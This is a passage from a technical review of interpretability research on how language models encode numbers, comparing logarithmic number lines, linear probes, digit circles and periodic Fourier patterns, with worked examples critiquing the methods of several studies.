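The index starts from the average coordinate of each group of numbers. The groups lie around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so each is about ten times as large as the one before. Gap i is the distance on the axis between the averages of groups i and i + 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues use least squares to find the positive constants α and β that best satisfy

gap i ≈ α · β^i.

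The constant α only sets the scale. The scaling rate index is β, the ratio of each gap to the one before.

Suppose four groups have averages of 0, 5, 8.5 and 10.95. The gaps are 5, 3.5 and 2.45, each 0.7 times the previous one, so the index is 0.7. If the pattern continued, the averages would approach 16.7 without passing it.

To see what other values mean, we can calculate the index for axes whose form we know. This table uses every number in the first four groups (1 to 20, and 40 numbers each around 100, 1,000 and 10,000):

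| Coordinate of a number x | Gaps between group averages | Scaling rate index |
|---|---|---|
| x itself (even spacing) | 90, 900, 9,000 | 10 |
| Square root of x | 6.9, 21.6, 68.4 | 3.2 |
| Base-10 logarithm of x | 1.08, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Number of digits in x | 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.01 |

The index is 10 for even spacing, about 1 for logarithmic spacing, and below 1 for compression stronger than a logarithm. If the coordinate is x raised to a power p, the index is about 10^p. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. An axis that reflects only the length of a number also looks logarithmic, because each group has, on average, one more digit than the one before.

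The fit uses very few data points. Four groups give three gaps from which to estimate two constants, and three groups give two gaps, which the formula always fits exactly. One misplaced average can therefore change the result noticeably. If the second average in the example were 4 instead of 5, the gaps would be 4, 4.5 and 2.45, and the index would rise from 0.7 to 0.83.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also define the fit inconsistently. They first apply the formula to the gaps, as above, but later apply it to the group averages themselves. For the averages 0, 5, 8.5 and 10.95, the second version gives a β of about 1.7 instead of 0.7, and adding 10 to every coordinate changes it to about 1.2. PCA coordinates are centred on zero, so some averages are negative, and α · β^i can never match those. The researchers treat β = 1 as logarithmic, which makes sense only for gaps, because averages that fit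 the formula with β = 1 would all be equal. The values below are therefore best read as ratios of gaps.

### Values under PCA and PLS

| Model | Index, PCA | Index, PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, all six models are far closer to logarithmic spacing than to even spacing. Even a value of 1.33 corresponds to a coordinate of about x^0.12, whereas even spacing would be x^1, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with higher values as approaching linear spacing. The value for Llama-3.1-8B means little because the numbers were poorly ordered (rho = 0.41).

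The compression may not be specific to numbers. In Pythia, the index was 0.54 for numbers and 0.53 for the random letter strings, which PC1 could have ordered only by length. In Mistral, the strings were equally well ordered but more compressed than the numbers, with an index of 0.60. An axis that tracks length, with each extra character adding a little less than the last, would explain the letter-string results in both models and could explain Pythia's result for numbers.

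The index is harder to interpret in the second experiment, on birth years. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50, which AlQuabeh and colleagues describe as high compression. However, they divided the people into four groups of equal size, whose average birth years don't rise by powers of ten. The first group covers more years because fewer of the people were born in earlier centuries. If the averages were 1700, 1880, 1940 and 1975, for example, a perfectly even axis would have an index of about 0.4. Without the actual averages, 0.50 could mean even spacing or some degree of compression.

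### How PLS gives the axis the spacing of its target

PLS gave a higher index than PCA in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision. They fitted PLS to the raw numbers, which they think distorts the original spacing, so they rely on the PCA values.

The spacing along a PLS axis can come entirely from the target values. Suppose that the hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each group of numbers, and that every cluster is equally far from every other, like the corners of a tetrahedron. These clusters have no order or spacing along a line. But PLS multiplies each hidden state by its centred target value and adds up the results, which in this case spaces the clusters along the axis exactly as their targets are spaced. The index is therefore 10 if the targets are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, but 1 if the targets are the logarithms of those numbers.

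Real hidden states presumably combine some ordered structure with differences specific to each group. If the ordered part is logarithmic, the PLS index falls between 1 and 10, as it does in five of the six models. Mistral is the exception, with an index of 14.87 and a standard deviation of 8.28 between runs. When the first gaps are close to zero, a small change in them changes the ratio a lot.

If all the hidden states lay on one straight line, every axis would show the same spacing. For GPT-2 Large, the index was 0.58 with PCA and 1.15 with PLS, with the two scores taken from neighbouring layers. The numbers therefore probably don't lie on a single straight line, and their spacing depends on the axis.

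PCA can also distort the spacing. If the numbers lie along a curve, projecting them onto PC1 flattens the curve and makes the gaps near both ends look narrower than they are. A later study avoided this problem by measuring distances between hidden states directly.

### What "linearly" meant in the probing study

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) made the claim of linear encoding in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They wrote 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, and gave them to Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, they trained a ridge regression to recover the first number in the problem from the hidden state at its last digit. They used 80% of the problems for training and the rest for validation and testing.

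On new problems, the linear probe's predictions correlated very strongly with the true values at every layer. But even at the best layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true value. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the encoding is linear or close to it.

In all their experiments, however, Zhu and colleagues had the probes predict the base-2 logarithm of each number instead of the number itself, because regression on raw values over such a wide range could give misleading results. "Linearly" therefore means that a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state gives the logarithm of the number, which a logarithmic number line would make possible.

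Two later papers describe the study in ways that don't match its published method. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite it as an example of the common assumption that models space numbers evenly, and Cacioli writes that its probes worked best with linear rather than logarithmic targets.

The strong correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the problems cover nine lengths equally, so predicting each number's logarithm from its digit count alone already gives an R-squared of 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave numbers of the same length nearly the same prediction. By layer 10, its predictions were close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines the estimate.

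Their control task is better evidence that the probes recovered more than length. For each problem, they drew a random number with as many digits as the real ones and trained probes to predict it. These control probes could use only length, and they always did worse than the probes for the real numbers. At positions where the model had not yet read the second number, probes for that number did no better than the control, as expected.

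In the same study, fewer predictions were within 1% when the numbers were longer, which AlQuabeh and colleagues take as a sign of logarithmic encoding. But on a logarithmic axis, a fixed amount of noise produces the same percentage error for 12 as for 12 million, so the share within 1% should stay constant. A falling share means that relative precision got worse, which neither even nor logarithmic spacing explains by itself. The model may retain the last digits of a long number less well.

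More recent probes also use logarithms. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes on numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% for new numbers in artificial prompts and 19% for numbers in scientific papers, where R-squared was only 0.51. A probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with an R-squared of 0.56 or 0.34 depending on the direction. This suggests that a good fit in a narrow set of prompts doesn't establish a common axis for size.

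### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between hidden states with the distances a theory predicts, so it doesn't require choosing an axis. If numbers are evenly spaced, the predicted distance between a and b is |a − b|, so 100 and 1,000 should be 100 times as far apart as 1 and 10. If the spacing is logarithmic, the predicted distance is |log a − log b|, and both pairs should be equally far apart.

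Cacioli applied this method to 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each averaged over five sentences. In the upper half of Llama-3-8B's layers, the results were:

| Predicted spacing | Rank correlation with measured distances | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.93–0.96 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Even | 0.51–0.69 | 0.14–0.32 |

Even spacing gets a moderate correlation because its predictions partly agree with those of logarithmic spacing. For example, both put 1 and 1,000 furthest apart. But logarithmic spacing fitted better at all 16 of these layers in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with two ways of measuring distance. The same was true of durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. In Qwen2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, logarithmic spacing also fitted better throughout, but less closely, with an R-squared of at most 0.54 outside the last layer.

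Cacioli also fitted a power function, in which the predicted distance between a and b is |a^p − b^p|. An exponent p of 1 means even spacing, and the spacing approaches logarithmic as p approaches 0. For numbers, p was about 0.01 in all three models, which would correspond to a scaling rate index of 1.02. This close agreement could reflect a real similarity between the models, or the fitting procedure could have had a lower limit near 0.01.

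Cacioli compared no predictions with stronger compression than a logarithm, so this study can't confirm the values of 0.54 and 0.58 found for Pythia and GPT-2. Cacioli acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves with similar compression. Digit count is a less likely explanation here than for the scaling rate index, because it accounted for much less of the variation in distances than size did.

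Logarithmic spacing describes the broad arrangement from 1 to 1,000 much better than the distances between nearby numbers. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli compared logarithmic predictions with the distances between 13 numbers from 70 to 130. In the six models, the rank correlation at the best layer ranged from 0.14 to 0.44, compared with 0.60 to 0.93 for the numbers from 4 to 20. Adding a fixed extra distance between two-digit and three-digit numbers improved the fit in every model.

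### Which claims can both be true

Cacioli proposed reconciling the two earlier studies by treating the overall arrangement as logarithmic, as AlQuabeh and colleagues found, but nearly straight over short stretches, as any smooth curve is, so that linear probes can still recover values. The mathematics is correct, since between 100 and 110 a logarithmic curve deviates from a straight line by about 1% of its total rise over that range.

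But this can't be why the probes of Zhu and colleagues worked, because their numbers ranged from 10 to nearly 10 billion. The probes also didn't need a short range, because they predicted logarithms. If a model's hidden states contain a logarithmic number line, a linear probe can read the logarithm from it over the whole range.

An evenly spaced axis can also exist alongside logarithmic distances. Suppose a hidden state contains only two values, log₁₀ x and x/100,000. Between 1,000 and 10,000, the first value changes by 1 and the second by 0.09, so the distance between the two states is √(1 + 0.0081), or about 1.004. Distances between powers of ten up to 10,000 are almost exactly logarithmic, and PC1 would follow the logarithm. A probe could still read x perfectly from the second value if there was little noise.

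If PC1 and distances are both roughly logarithmic, a linear probe could still recover both the logarithm and the plain value. But even spacing and logarithmic spacing can't both describe the main arrangement of the same hidden states over a wide range. Here the evidence favours logarithmic spacing, or something close to it, and Zhu and colleagues' results don't count against it.

They don't count strongly for it either, because a fitted axis can take its spacing from the target, as the example with four clusters showed. Testing on held-out numbers gives some protection, since the probe has to place numbers it wasn't trained on, but a probe that combines information about individual digits could do that too. A more direct comparison would be to train one probe on plain values and another on logarithms, using the same hidden states, and test both on new numbers within several narrow and wide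 ranges.

### The frequency of numbers as a possible cause

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited precision should devote more of it to values that occur often. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) works out what this would imply for a number line.

They assume that a model represents each number n by one coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1, with the same amount of noise everywhere. Where the slope φ′(n) is steep, neighbouring numbers are further apart and easier to distinguish. If p(n) is the frequency of n, and training rewards distinguishing numbers in proportion to their frequency, the best arrangement maximises

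∫ p(n) log φ′(n) dn,

while the total length of the axis, ∫ φ′(n) dn, stays at 1. At the optimum, moving a little length from one part of the axis to another must bring no gain. The gain from extra length at n is p(n)/φ′(n), so this ratio has to be the same everywhere, and φ′(n) must be proportional to p(n). The coordinate of a number is then the share of all number occurrences that are no larger than it. If frequency falls as 1/n, the coordinate is logarithmic.

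Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell as n^−0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n to predict roughly logarithmic spacing. However, under the formula from Wu and colleagues, the ideal coordinate would be proportional to n^0.23, apart from a constant, with a scaling rate index of about 1.7, while Cacioli's measured distances implied an index of 1.02. The theory correctly predicts compression, but the models appear to compress numbers more than it predicts from these frequencies. The documents came from a public collection, so frequencies in the models' own training data may have been different.

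A language model also differs from the idealised system in having thousands of dimensions instead of one coordinate, and in being trained to predict the next token, not to tell neighbouring numbers apart. Wu and colleagues say their result describes the best code under their assumptions and that real models follow it only partly. In 17 models, they found some neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily with a number's size and others that responded most to a particular range. The second kind doesn't contradict the theory, since many such neurons together could still produce a logarithmic axis.

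If frequency shapes the spacing, models trained on text with different number frequencies should have differently compressed number lines. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, using nine base models (models not further trained as assistants) and the four documented text collections used to train them. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in each collection and measured how steeply frequency fell with size. They then used PCA to estimate how compressed each model's number line was. The number line was less compressed where frequency fell less steeply, as the theory predicts. Models with less compressed lines were also more accurate at comparing numbers.

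These results are correlational, and there is less evidence than the count of nine models suggests, because the models were trained on only four collections and so cover only four frequency patterns. If the order of those patterns were unrelated to the order of compression, the two would still match perfectly 1 time in 24. Models trained on different collections may also differ in size, tokenizer and training method, any of which could affect the spacing. The formula from Wu and colleagues allows a stricter test, because it predicts the amount of compression as well as the direction. The index should be about 1.6 if frequency falls as n^−0.8, and 1 if it falls as n^−1.

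The most convincing test would change the numbers in the training text and leave everything else the same. *Convergent Evolution* describes experiments of this kind, but they examined repeating patterns in number embeddings rather than spacing. One experiment swapped numbers between passages, which preserved their frequencies but broke their connection with the surrounding words. If models trained on such text still had logarithmic number lines, frequency alone would be enough to produce them. If the compression disappeared, the contexts in which people use numbers must also contribute.

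### Scatter around each position

How well a model can distinguish numbers depends on how much the hidden states for each number vary, as well as on their average positions. In experiments with animals, the spread of estimates of a quantity typically grows in proportion to its size, a pattern called scalar variability. Cacioli (2026) looked for this pattern in the hidden states from the earlier study of 26 numbers in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*.

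For each number, Cacioli measured how far the hidden states from the five sentences were from their average, then fitted a power of n to this scatter. An exponent of 1 would mean that scatter grows in proportion to the number, and 0 that it stays constant. The average exponents over the upper half of the layers were:

| Where scatter is measured | Llama-3-8B (base) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
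|---|---|---|---|
| Along PC1 | −0.085 | −0.189 | −0.210 |
| Over all dimensions | −0.031 | −0.046 | −0.042 |
| Over all dimensions, after removing shifts shared by a sentence | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

In all three models, the scatter at each of these layers was smaller for larger numbers. Along PC1, the exponents imply that the scatter for 1,000 is 23–56% of the scatter for 1. After Cacioli removed the shifts shared by all numbers in a sentence, the decline over all dimensions was only 3–6%. Five sentences give a rough estimate of the scatter for any single number. The scatter reflects context rather than random noise, because a model produces the same hidden state each time it reads the same text.

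Cacioli suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts during training, which spreads out their hidden states. In support of this, numbers that were more frequent in the web documents had more scattered hidden states, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. But smaller numbers are also more frequent, so we can't separate the effect of frequency from that of size using this correlation.

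Cacioli concludes that the models space numbers logarithmically, as animals do, but have the opposite pattern of noise. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because the two noise patterns refer to different scales. Dehaene pointed out in 2003 that constant noise on a logarithmic scale and proportional noise on an even scale lead to the same behaviour. The benchmark exponent for how noise grows with the number is therefore 1 on an evenly spaced axis and 0 on a logarithmic one.

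We can convert the scatter along PC1 back into ordinary numbers if we assume the axis is logarithmic. A small shift s on a logarithmic axis changes a number n by about n · s, so the converted scatter grows roughly as n^0.8 to n^0.9. This is somewhat slower than the proportional growth of scalar variability, but much closer to it than to the opposite pattern. If a model compared numbers by their positions on this axis, it would be slightly better at telling 900 from 1,000 than 9 from 10, whereas Weber's law predicts both pairs are equally hard.

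## Digits, spelling and periodic patterns that can imitate or hide a number line

To copy 785 correctly, a language model has to represent its digits as well as its size. Researchers have found codes for individual digits, spelling and remainders in the same kinds of hidden states that seem to contain number lines. Some of these codes can produce a high rho without directly recording size, and others can keep a real number line from appearing on PC1.

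### A separate circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the errors Llama-3-8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 when the correct total was 833. If the model were adding noisy sizes, most of its wrong answers should be only slightly off, such as 831 or 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit.

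A missed carry would also produce errors of exactly 10 or 100, so these mistakes may come from how the model adds rather than how it stores numbers. A second test, by Levy and Geva, avoids this problem by asking the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit. The model got 8% of the pairs wrong when the hundreds digit differed, 3% for the tens and 6% for the units. If the model compared positions on a number line, the hundreds should have been the easiest, because those pairs are the furthest apart (121 is much further from 921 than from 128).

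They then looked for the digits in the hidden states with a circular probe. For each digit position, the probe is a linear map from the hidden state to a point in a plane, which it learns by least squares. The target for digit t is

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which spaces the ten digits evenly around a circle, with 9 next to 0. To read a digit from a new hidden state, one applies the map and converts the angle of the resulting point back into a digit. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average over the layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and none of the rest exceeded 16%.

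Success with a circular probe doesn't prove that the digits lie on a circle. If each digit had its own unrelated direction in the hidden state, a linear map could send the ten directions to any ten points, including a circle with the digits in scrambled order. A probe trained on scrambled targets would be a useful control. Levy and Geva have other evidence for circles. Ordinary linear probes recovered the digits less accurately, and the average hidden states for the ten tens digits formed a roughly circular pattern on the first two principal components.

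Another edit moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10 and so turn 375 into 325. After this edit at layer 3, Llama-3-8B answered prompts such as "375 + 0 =" with exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, and with something close to it about half the time. An edit along a linear size direction produced its intended number less than 1% of the time.

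One probe that treated the entire number as one of 2,000 positions on a circle almost never recovered it exactly. This is weak evidence against a number line, because the probe fails even if it is off by one position. A model could represent size to within 5% and the probe could still score close to zero.

### Why a circle is decodable but out of order

Ten points spaced evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction of the plane, so small irregularities decide where PC1 points. The direction that best orders the digits gives these coordinates:

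| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Along one direction, low digits are on one side and high digits are on the other, but 0 has the same coordinate as 4, and 5 has the same coordinate as 9. The rank correlation (rho) between this coordinate and digit value is 0.77. Along the direction at right angles, rho is 0. PCA could return either direction, although the two coordinates together identify every digit.

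Suppose the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 contain one circle for the tens digit and another for the units digit. Four coordinates then identify all 100 numbers exactly. PC1 lies in the plane of the larger circle, so rho can reach about 0.76 if the tens circle is slightly larger but is below 0.1 if the units circle is larger. A small change in the circles' relative size can therefore make a number line seem to appear or vanish, with no change in what a probe can read.

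If the numbers lie on an arc of half a circle or less, PC1 runs parallel to the line joining the ends of the arc, and every number is in order along it. The ends fold back only if the arc is longer than half a circle. Levy and Geva plotted the numbers from 0 to 999 at layer 2 of Llama-3-8B and saw two half circles, a small one for the numbers up to 99 and a larger one for the rest, with numbers increasing clockwise along both. They read this as a sign of circular digits, but an open half circle looks just as much like a bent number line. On a digit circle, the 900s should come back round towards the start.

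### Similar size or similar spelling

The same characters can be a quantity or a name, as with 911. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The second is based on the difference between logarithms. For positive numbers it comes to nearly

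1 − smaller number / larger number.

The numbers 100 and 200 are only one edit apart, but their logarithmic distance is 0.5. Edit distance and logarithmic distance can also rank pairs in opposite order. The number 785 is much closer to 791 than to 685 in logarithmic distance (0.008 versus 0.13), but it is two edits from 791 and one from 685.

Marjieh and colleagues used both distances to predict the ratings. They also repeated the experiment with each number wrapped in int() or str(), which programmers use to mark something as a whole number or as text. These are the average shares of variation that each distance predicted (R-squared):

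| Prompt | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

With the plain prompt, edit distance added about 0.12 to what logarithmic distance already predicted. That prompt didn't specify what kind of similarity it meant, but the models still used spelling when the prompt marked the numbers as whole numbers, and in a scenario where only size mattered. In that scenario, Marjieh and colleagues asked for a test tube with a concentration close to 785 parts per million and offered 685 or 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the option with the similar spelling on 37% of three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit problems. GPT-4o did so on 0.02% and 0.41%, respectively.

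The researchers also trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the end of the rating prompt. The predictions of a probe for logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with the true logarithmic distances and at 0.39 with the edit distances. A probe for edit distance was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.65. So both kinds of distance are available just before the model answers. But this evidence comes from pairs of numbers, and the model may compute either distance only when asked to compare them.

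Spelling could either hide a number line in a PCA plot or imitate one. Among three-digit numbers, a pure spelling code puts 200 as far from 100 as from 900, so PC1 would separate some digits from others in no particular order. When numbers differ in length, their spellings differ by at least one edit for every extra digit. PC1 would then tend to separate short numbers from long ones, and rho could be high for the same reason as with digit count. Restricting the test to numbers of one length removes this length effect. To check whether spelling is hiding a number line, one could compare pairs such as 199 and 200, which are neighbours in size but share no digit at any position, with pairs such as 200 and 300. If the hidden states reflect mainly size, 199 and 200 should be closer together.

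### Waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers

The circles and spelling codes both depend on digits, but other research looks for repeating patterns without assuming what causes them. In many models, the values along a direction in the embedding table rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers go from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform splits such a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. A wave with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 follows the last digit.

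Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around this pattern. It maps an embedding to 100 values, compares them with a combination of sines and cosines for each number from 0 to 999, and picks the best match. They tested it on numbers left out of the probe's training, using models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. The probe identified nearly all of these numbers in most models and outperformed linear probes for both plain and logarithmic values. It scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

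Accuracy here counts only exact whole numbers, so a linear probe that was off by 1 got no credit. The result therefore shows that waves carry more precise information than a straight axis does, but there could also be an approximate number line. The waves also aren't necessary for accurate addition, since OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05% of additions wrong despite having irregular embeddings that the probe decoded poorly.

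The pattern continues after the embeddings. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, took hidden states from six models as they processed recipes, medical codes, legal dates and word problems. In most layers, their wave-based probes identified more than 90% of numbers absent from the probes' training set. Most of the weaker results were in the first and last layers. Probes trained on this varied text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts failed on the text. This is another reason to be careful with axes fitted to a single template.

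*Convergent Evolution* investigated the source of these periodic patterns and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model tested, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in word embeddings that predate modern language models. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on text in which every number had been replaced by a random draw that left the overall frequencies unchanged. The peaks remained, but a linear probe could no longer identify which numbers had the same remainder after division by 10.

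The same paper proves why a peak isn't enough. Group the numbers from 0 to N − 1 by their remainder after division by T, where T divides N, and average the embeddings in each group. Let Φ be the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers. Then

Φ / N = the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average.

If Φ is zero, the group averages are all the same, so a linear probe has no difference between them to use. A large Φ guarantees only that the averages differ, because the numbers within each group may still be so spread out that the groups overlap completely.

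The proof uses a one-dimensional example that is useful here for another reason. Give each number n the coordinate

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit),

which is the case T = 10. The paper plots the numbers from 0 to 999 with A = 5 and B = 31. The numbers 7, 8 and 9 are then at 35, 40 and 45, slightly past 10, which is at 31. Apart from small overlaps like this one, all the numbers are in order, and rho works out at 0.99998. Yet the wave with period 10 is 2.6 times as strong as those with neighbouring periods, and a linear probe can barely beat the 10% it would get by guessing the last digit. So a peak at period 10 doesn't count against a number line. It can come from slightly uneven steps along one.

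Waves can also imitate a number line if the researcher uses a supervised method. Suppose the hidden states represent each digit of a three-digit number only by waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2. None of these waves rises steadily from 0 to 9, but a weighted sum of them can approximate a steady rise. The best weighted sum predicts the digit with an R-squared of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the period-10 wave alone. Adding the predictions for the hundreds, tens and units, weighted by 100, 10 and 1, then predicts the numbers from 0 to 999, again with an R-squared of 0.84.

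PLS with enough components, or any linear probe, could find this axis. Holding out random numbers wouldn't distinguish it from a number line the model uses, because a held-out number such as 472 shares digits with many numbers in the training set. The axis would exist and could order numbers well, but the model might never combine the waves in this way. PCA is less likely to find such an axis because it isn't fitted to a target.

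The function of these waves is hard to determine even when they are clearly visible. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June, with offsets of up to 95 months. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 36% to 72% and made the waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 more regular. But copying only the cleaner waves into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37%, so they weren't enough to produce the improvement. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

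### When a bent line looks like a wave

PCA can produce waves even when the hidden states contain no repeating pattern. One example is a code in which the number k is k ones followed by zeros. With five entries, 3 is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each step to the next number changes one entry that no other step changes, so the numbers form a path that turns a right angle at every step and never returns to an earlier point.

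For N numbers, one can work out the principal components exactly. On component j, the coordinate of k is proportional to

cos(πj(k − ½) / N).

For the numbers from 1 to 100, the first three components are:

| Component | Shape from 1 to 100 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Half a wave, steadily falling | 61% |
| PC2 | One full wave, down and up again | 15% |
| PC3 | One and a half waves | 7% |

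A plot of PC1 against PC2 shows a parabola, which statisticians call an arch or horseshoe. The numbers are in perfect order on PC1, but the gap between 50 and 51 is 32 times as wide as the gap between 1 and 2, even though the two pairs are equally far apart in the original states. Someone might conclude from the arch that the numbers lie on part of a circle, or from the higher components that the model uses waves.

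The period of the waves helps to tell the cases apart. In this example, it depends on the sample size. With 1,000 numbers, the first 16 components have periods from 2,000 down to 125, and these periods would change if we took only the first 500 numbers. A wave with period 10 wouldn't appear until component 200, which has less than 0.002% of the variance. Kadlčík and colleagues cite wave-like PCA plots as support for their probe. Such plots alone are weak evidence, but a bent line can't explain strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

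Real models contain curves like this. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, which does not appear in any token. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. Plotted on the first three, the averages followed a curve that looked like a helix.

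A linear probe could still predict the count with an R-squared of 0.985. Without the PCA, this result would have suggested that the counts lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise. A single straight axis would leave neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish, and giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use too many dimensions. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps neighbours apart. When the researchers replaced the average state for one count with that for another within the six dimensions, the model changed where it broke the line. Todd and colleagues worked with a similar helical curve in Llama-3.1-8B.

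A character count isn't a written number, so these results don't show that the hidden states for 1 to 150 lie on such a curve. Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in other quantities and found none for the size of numbers in web pages. They suggest that clean one-dimensional curves appear when a model can work out the quantity from the current token, as with brackets. They also suggest that quantities that are spread over several tokens or depend on meaning give messier arrangements. They call this explanation tentative because it rests on four tasks.

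A helix can contain both a number line and a digit circle. Kadlčík and colleagues cite earlier work that found a helix in a model doing addition. If the numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a helix with ten numbers per turn, they form a circle that shows the last digit when seen from above, and they rise in order when seen from the side. Each horizontal direction has a variance of half the squared radius, and the vertical direction has a variance of about a twelfth of the squared height. PC1 is therefore vertical if the helix is taller than about 2.4 times its radius, and rho is then close to 1. If the helix is much flatter, PC1 is horizontal and rho is below 0.1, even though the height still gives the exact size of each number.

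### What Cacioli's controls rule out

Cacioli ran several controls for these rival explanations on a set of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. As described above, the logarithm of size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances and digit count for 8–15%, which is good evidence that the hidden states reflect more than digit count.

The result is weaker evidence against digit codes in general, because every number in the sample except 15 and 150 is a single non-zero digit, alone or followed by zeros. Length and first digit completely determine the size of such a number, so a model that stored only these two things could produce the same distances. It would still have to order the digits by size, with 7 between 6 and 8, which a pure spelling code wouldn't do. The result therefore supports some ordered code, but the order could be among first digits instead of whole numbers.

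A second control left out the one number that isn't a single token in Llama-3, presumably 1,000, and the fit barely changed, so token count doesn't explain the pattern there. But Levy and Geva found digit codes for single-token numbers in the same model family, so this control doesn't address those codes.

The third control is for frequency, because small numbers are more common than large ones and common words might cluster together for reasons unrelated to size. Cacioli chose 26 nouns with probabilities similar to those of the 26 numbers and measured the distances between their hidden states. The nouns formed no comparable gradient. Their distances had a rank correlation of 0.41–0.66 with differences in meaning but only 0.04–0.17 with differences in frequency. This is good evidence that frequency alone doesn't arrange hidden states along a line, though it could still affect the spacing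 of numbers that are already in order.

None of the controls tested for waves. Cacioli planned to look for leftover periodic patterns only if the simple size models fitted badly, with an R-squared below 0.20 at most layers. The lowest value in the two main models was 0.68, so the test never took place. It would have found little with these numbers anyway, because 16 of the 17 numbers above 9 end in 0 and the other is 15, so waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 would barely vary among them. A good fit on this sample is compatible with strong waves that would appear if one added numbers like 43 and 87.

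### How size and digit codes can coexist

The two sets of findings come partly from the same model, Llama-3-8B. Distances between its hidden states broadly follow the logarithm of size, and a probe can also read each digit from them. Both codes can fit because three digit circles need only six dimensions and a size axis needs one, out of 4,096. Levy and Geva acknowledge that models may hold several redundant representations of the same number. The codes would also suit different tasks. Copying and addition need exact digits, because 785 and 786 must not be confused, while an approximate size is enough to judge that 785 is a plausible price for a laptop.

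A number line is hard to separate from digit effects because removing everything the digits can predict may remove the number line too. The size of a three-digit number is exactly 100 times its first digit plus 10 times its second plus its third. A regression that can give each digit in each position its own value will therefore account for all of the size, and no order will remain after its predictions are removed, even if the model has a perfect number line.

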